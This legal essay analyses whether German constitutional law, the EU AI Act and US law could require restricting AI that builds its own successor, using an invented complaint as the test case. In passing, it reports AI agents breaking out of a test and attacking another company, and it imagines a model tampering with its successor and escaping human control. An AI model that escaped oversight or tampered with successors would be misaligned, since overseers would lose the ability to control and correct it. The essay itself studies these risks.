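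Even once it is in force, the convention has limited reach over companies. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but for other companies each state may either apply the convention's principles or deal with the risks by other suitable measures. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

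| | Whom it binds | What it forbids | What can outweigh or lift the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalkar, 1978 | Parliament and the licensing authorities | Leaving essential decisions to the executive; licensing a reactor without the necessary precautions | Nothing, but citizens must bear the residual risk |
| Collider order, 2010 | The German state, as protector or participant | Ignoring a catastrophe that scientists cannot exclude | Nothing, but a purely hypothetical danger does not count |
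| Climate order, 2021 | The German state, mainly parliament | Moving most of the burden of cutting emissions into the future without a plan | Other constitutional interests, which count for less as the climate warms |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Companies that offer the largest models in the EU | Leaving systemic risks unassessed or unreduced | The company's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, which the Commission can challenge |
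| Council of Europe convention, Art. 7 | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Failing to take measures that respect dignity and autonomy | National security interests; defence is outside the convention |

### An imagined complaint against AI that builds its successor

The following case is invented, and the predictions about it are analysis, not settled law. Jana, a 22-year-old student in Leipzig, files a constitutional complaint demanding that parliament ban companies from letting AI design and train its successor unless people can understand and stop the process.

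Jana has a fair chance of being allowed to bring the case. In the climate order, the Court did not reject the complaints on the ground that the law affected everyone else as much as the complainants. It also accepted that a future harm can affect someone's rights now if nobody can correct the course of events later. Jana would argue that this reasoning also applies to an AI that escapes human control. She can rely only on her own rights, because people not yet born have no rights they could enforce in court.

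EU law would make Jana's case harder. It left the German parliament room to make its own decisions in the Climate Change Act, but the AI Act applies directly in Germany and is meant to stop member states from adding their own restrictions. For models on the EU market, parliament may therefore be unable to do what she asks. It probably has more freedom over research before release, which is when an AI would normally build its successor.

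The state's duty to protect is easy to establish. The right to life and health obliges the state to protect people against private companies as well as natural dangers, and this duty would clearly cover a loss of control that killed people. It might not cover gradual disempowerment, since people could be well fed and healthy while machines decided everything important. The most useful passage in the climate order for that danger concerns people who survive but no longer have a meaningful social or political life. The Court based this idea on the guarantee of a minimum standard of living, which comes partly from the dignity clause and already includes some participation in society. It has never applied the idea to technology, so Jana would be asking it to take a large step.

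The absolute protection of dignity that decided the hijacked aircraft case would help her less, because that case concerned the state itself killing particular people. The state would only be failing to stop a company in her case, and the Court gives parliament far more freedom in deciding how to protect people than in deciding whether to harm them.

Jana's evidence is much better than the evidence in the collider case, where the dissenting physicists claimed only that nobody had refuted their theory. In 2026, leading AI researchers, including some at AI companies, warned that AI could speed up its own development. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. Britain's AI Security Institute believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The German government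 can hardly dismiss the question as fantasy, because its research ministry has paid for a project on whether AI could escape control and threaten humanity, which ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* describes.

Physicists assessing the collider could point to cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions for billions of years without doing harm. AI self-improvement has no comparable record, because no AI has ever built a long line of successors without human control.

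But the events of 2026 do not show that an AI would kill large numbers of people. Jana would have to explain each step from faster research to systems that nobody can check, and from there to a disaster that nobody can stop. There is some evidence for the early steps, but the last ones still rest mostly on argument. This would probably count as a danger that scientists discuss and cannot exclude, which is all the collider standard requires for a catastrophe of this size. A strict judge might object that the whole argument is hard to test if any one step is.

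Jana is most likely to lose on parliament's freedom to choose the means. Experts disagree about how large the danger is and how soon it might arrive. This helps her show that there is something to protect against, but it also helps the government, which may choose among defensible scientific views. The government would add that lawmakers have already acted, since the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risk of losing control. Under the climate order, Jana would have to show that these rules are plainly unsuitable or fall well short of their goal.

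Her best reply is to point to the exemption for research inside companies. If the danger arises before release, rules that mostly apply from release miss it, just as a climate policy without the goal of neutrality would miss the cause of warming. She could add that the EU passed the AI Act in 2024, before there was evidence that any company had doubled its pace with the help of AI. Under the Kalkar ruling, such a development can oblige lawmakers to review their decision. That gives her a reasonable argument for a review, but a much weaker one for the ban she wants.

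The Kalkar rule that parliament must take the essential decisions would give her only limited help, because it divides power between parliament and the executive. A reactor needed a licence, so some public body had to decide whether to grant it. A company needs no licence to train an AI model, and the rule does not clearly oblige parliament to introduce a licence requirement. The rule would matter more if a minister tried to permit or forbid such work without a statute.

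Jana could also try the freedom argument that succeeded in 2021, but it would probably fail. She would argue that if people lose control of AI, the state might have to shut down systems they need for their work and health care, and that parliament could avoid this by acting now. The climate complainants could point to a limited emissions budget and to Article 20a, which together made later restrictions almost certain. AI research has no comparable limit, and no article of the German constitution requires the state to keep AI under human control.

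Even if Jana won, the Court would most likely declare the present rules insufficient and give parliament a deadline, which was 21 months in the climate case. A company whose research moves at twice its old pace would make three and a half years' worth of progress in that time. Jana could ask for an interim order, as the woman in the collider case did, but judges rarely make a parliament legislate before they have decided a case. A German court also cannot stop a laboratory in California. The climate order obliges the state to seek international solutions, so the Court might realistically require the government to press for stricter EU rules or a treaty and to explain what it had done.

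Her case would be stronger if investigators found that a model in internal use had tampered with its successor and that no authority had been entitled to inspect the model. It would also be stronger if the German state funded or took part in such development, since the collider order requires the state to stop contributing to a catastrophic risk.

Legal scholars have come close to Jana's argument, but without relying on existing law alone. In *In Dubio Pro Futura*, Bublitz and Winter (2022) propose a new rule for legal decisions, roughly "when in doubt, for the future", to avert existential risks such as climate disasters and AI with the wrong aims. Their proposal suggests that they find current law insufficient. In *Reconceptualizing Constitutionalism in the AI Run Algorithmic Society*, Avbelj (2024) describes constitutional scholarship on AI as "still in its infancy", so a court would have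 little scholarship to build on.

### Why the same complaint would fail in the United States

An American Jana would probably lose before a court considered how dangerous AI is. In *DeShaney*, the case of the boy left with his violent father, the Supreme Court found that the state has no general duty to protect people from private violence. It recognised an exception for people the state holds against their will, such as prisoners, because they can't protect themselves. Many lower federal courts also allow claims if an official's own act exposed somebody to danger. Neither exception covers a government that merely fails to regulate an AI company.

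Jana would also have trouble getting a court to hear her case. Opponents of the collider also sued in the United States, under an environmental statute. Tan describes their group, Citizens Against the Large Hadron Collider, which the former nuclear safety officer Walter Wagner set up. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the opponents could not bring the case, partly because their fear of future harm was speculative. Jana's evidence is better, but she would still have to show that the harm came from something the government did and that a court order could prevent it.

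Some American lawyers want judges to be less reluctant to intervene. One of them, Eric Johnson, thinks courts must be ready to halt experiments like the collider if necessary, as *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) reports. He has suggested that judges who can't follow the physics can still ask whether the people vouching for an experiment have a reason to overlook its dangers. The same question applies well to AI, because a company that assesses its own models will earn less if it finds them too dangerous to use.

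State constitutions may also go further than the federal one. Montana's protects both human dignity and a clean and healthful environment, and in 2024 the state's Supreme Court relied on the environmental right to uphold a climate claim by young people. *DeShaney* also does not stop Congress from passing a law. But an American who wants AI development restricted has to persuade legislators, while a German can at least argue that the constitution already settles part of the question.

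### Could dignity require people to give up machines?

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a people destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years because they fear machines will overtake them. In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, Brownsword, a legal scholar at King's College London, asks whether human dignity could require something similar today. He is worried about the conditions people need to live as moral beings at all, and doesn't think people lose dignity because a computer beats them at the board game Go.

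He names three kinds. People need an environment in which they can survive, enough trust and predictability to make their own plans, and the chance to develop and use moral judgement. The third matters because, in his view, people express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing. Someone who lets an assistant program make every difficult choice may do nothing wrong and still lose the ability to make moral judgements.

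Brownsword doesn't want to weigh these conditions against a machine's advantages, because all other projects depend on them. He considers a proposal that would undermine them unreasonable, however many people support it. Here his view resembles absolute dignity, but it protects the conditions of everyone's life, whereas the object formula concerns what the state does to particular people, so his view fits self-improving AI better. Its weakness is that people will disagree about when a machine threatens the conditions, just as Brownsword admits they will disagree about what the conditions are. For example, an assistant that reminds someone to call his mother could weaken his sense of duty or help him to be a better son.

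Brownsword concludes that nobody should destroy the machines. He recommends international agencies to monitor how machine learning affects the basic conditions and take precautions if necessary. He also recommends national commissions to help each society agree on its terms for accepting such machines. Monitoring works only if the agencies notice a change early enough to act on it. Anthropic has admitted that it did not always notice promptly when its own research sped up, and an outside agency would know less than the company.

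Dignity can also be a reason to build machines. A man who can no longer speak may use AI to talk to his children in something like his old voice, and a blind woman can have a program read her letters instead of showing them to a neighbour. Machines can take over work that injures or humiliates people. The state's duty to protect life might also count in favour of AI that finds new medicines. Anyone who wants to destroy the machines for the sake of dignity has to explain to the people they help why their dignity matters less.

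This objection is strong against the Erewhonians but weaker against Jana. The man would keep his voice and the woman her letters under Jana's ban, because it covers only how companies make the next generation of AI. The ban could still delay a treatment that a later model would have found, and a patient who dies in the meantime suffers a real loss. The state can weigh that loss when deciding how much to restrict. But if a process might end people's control over their own future, the hope of benefits is a reason to make the process safe first, because patients need that future too.
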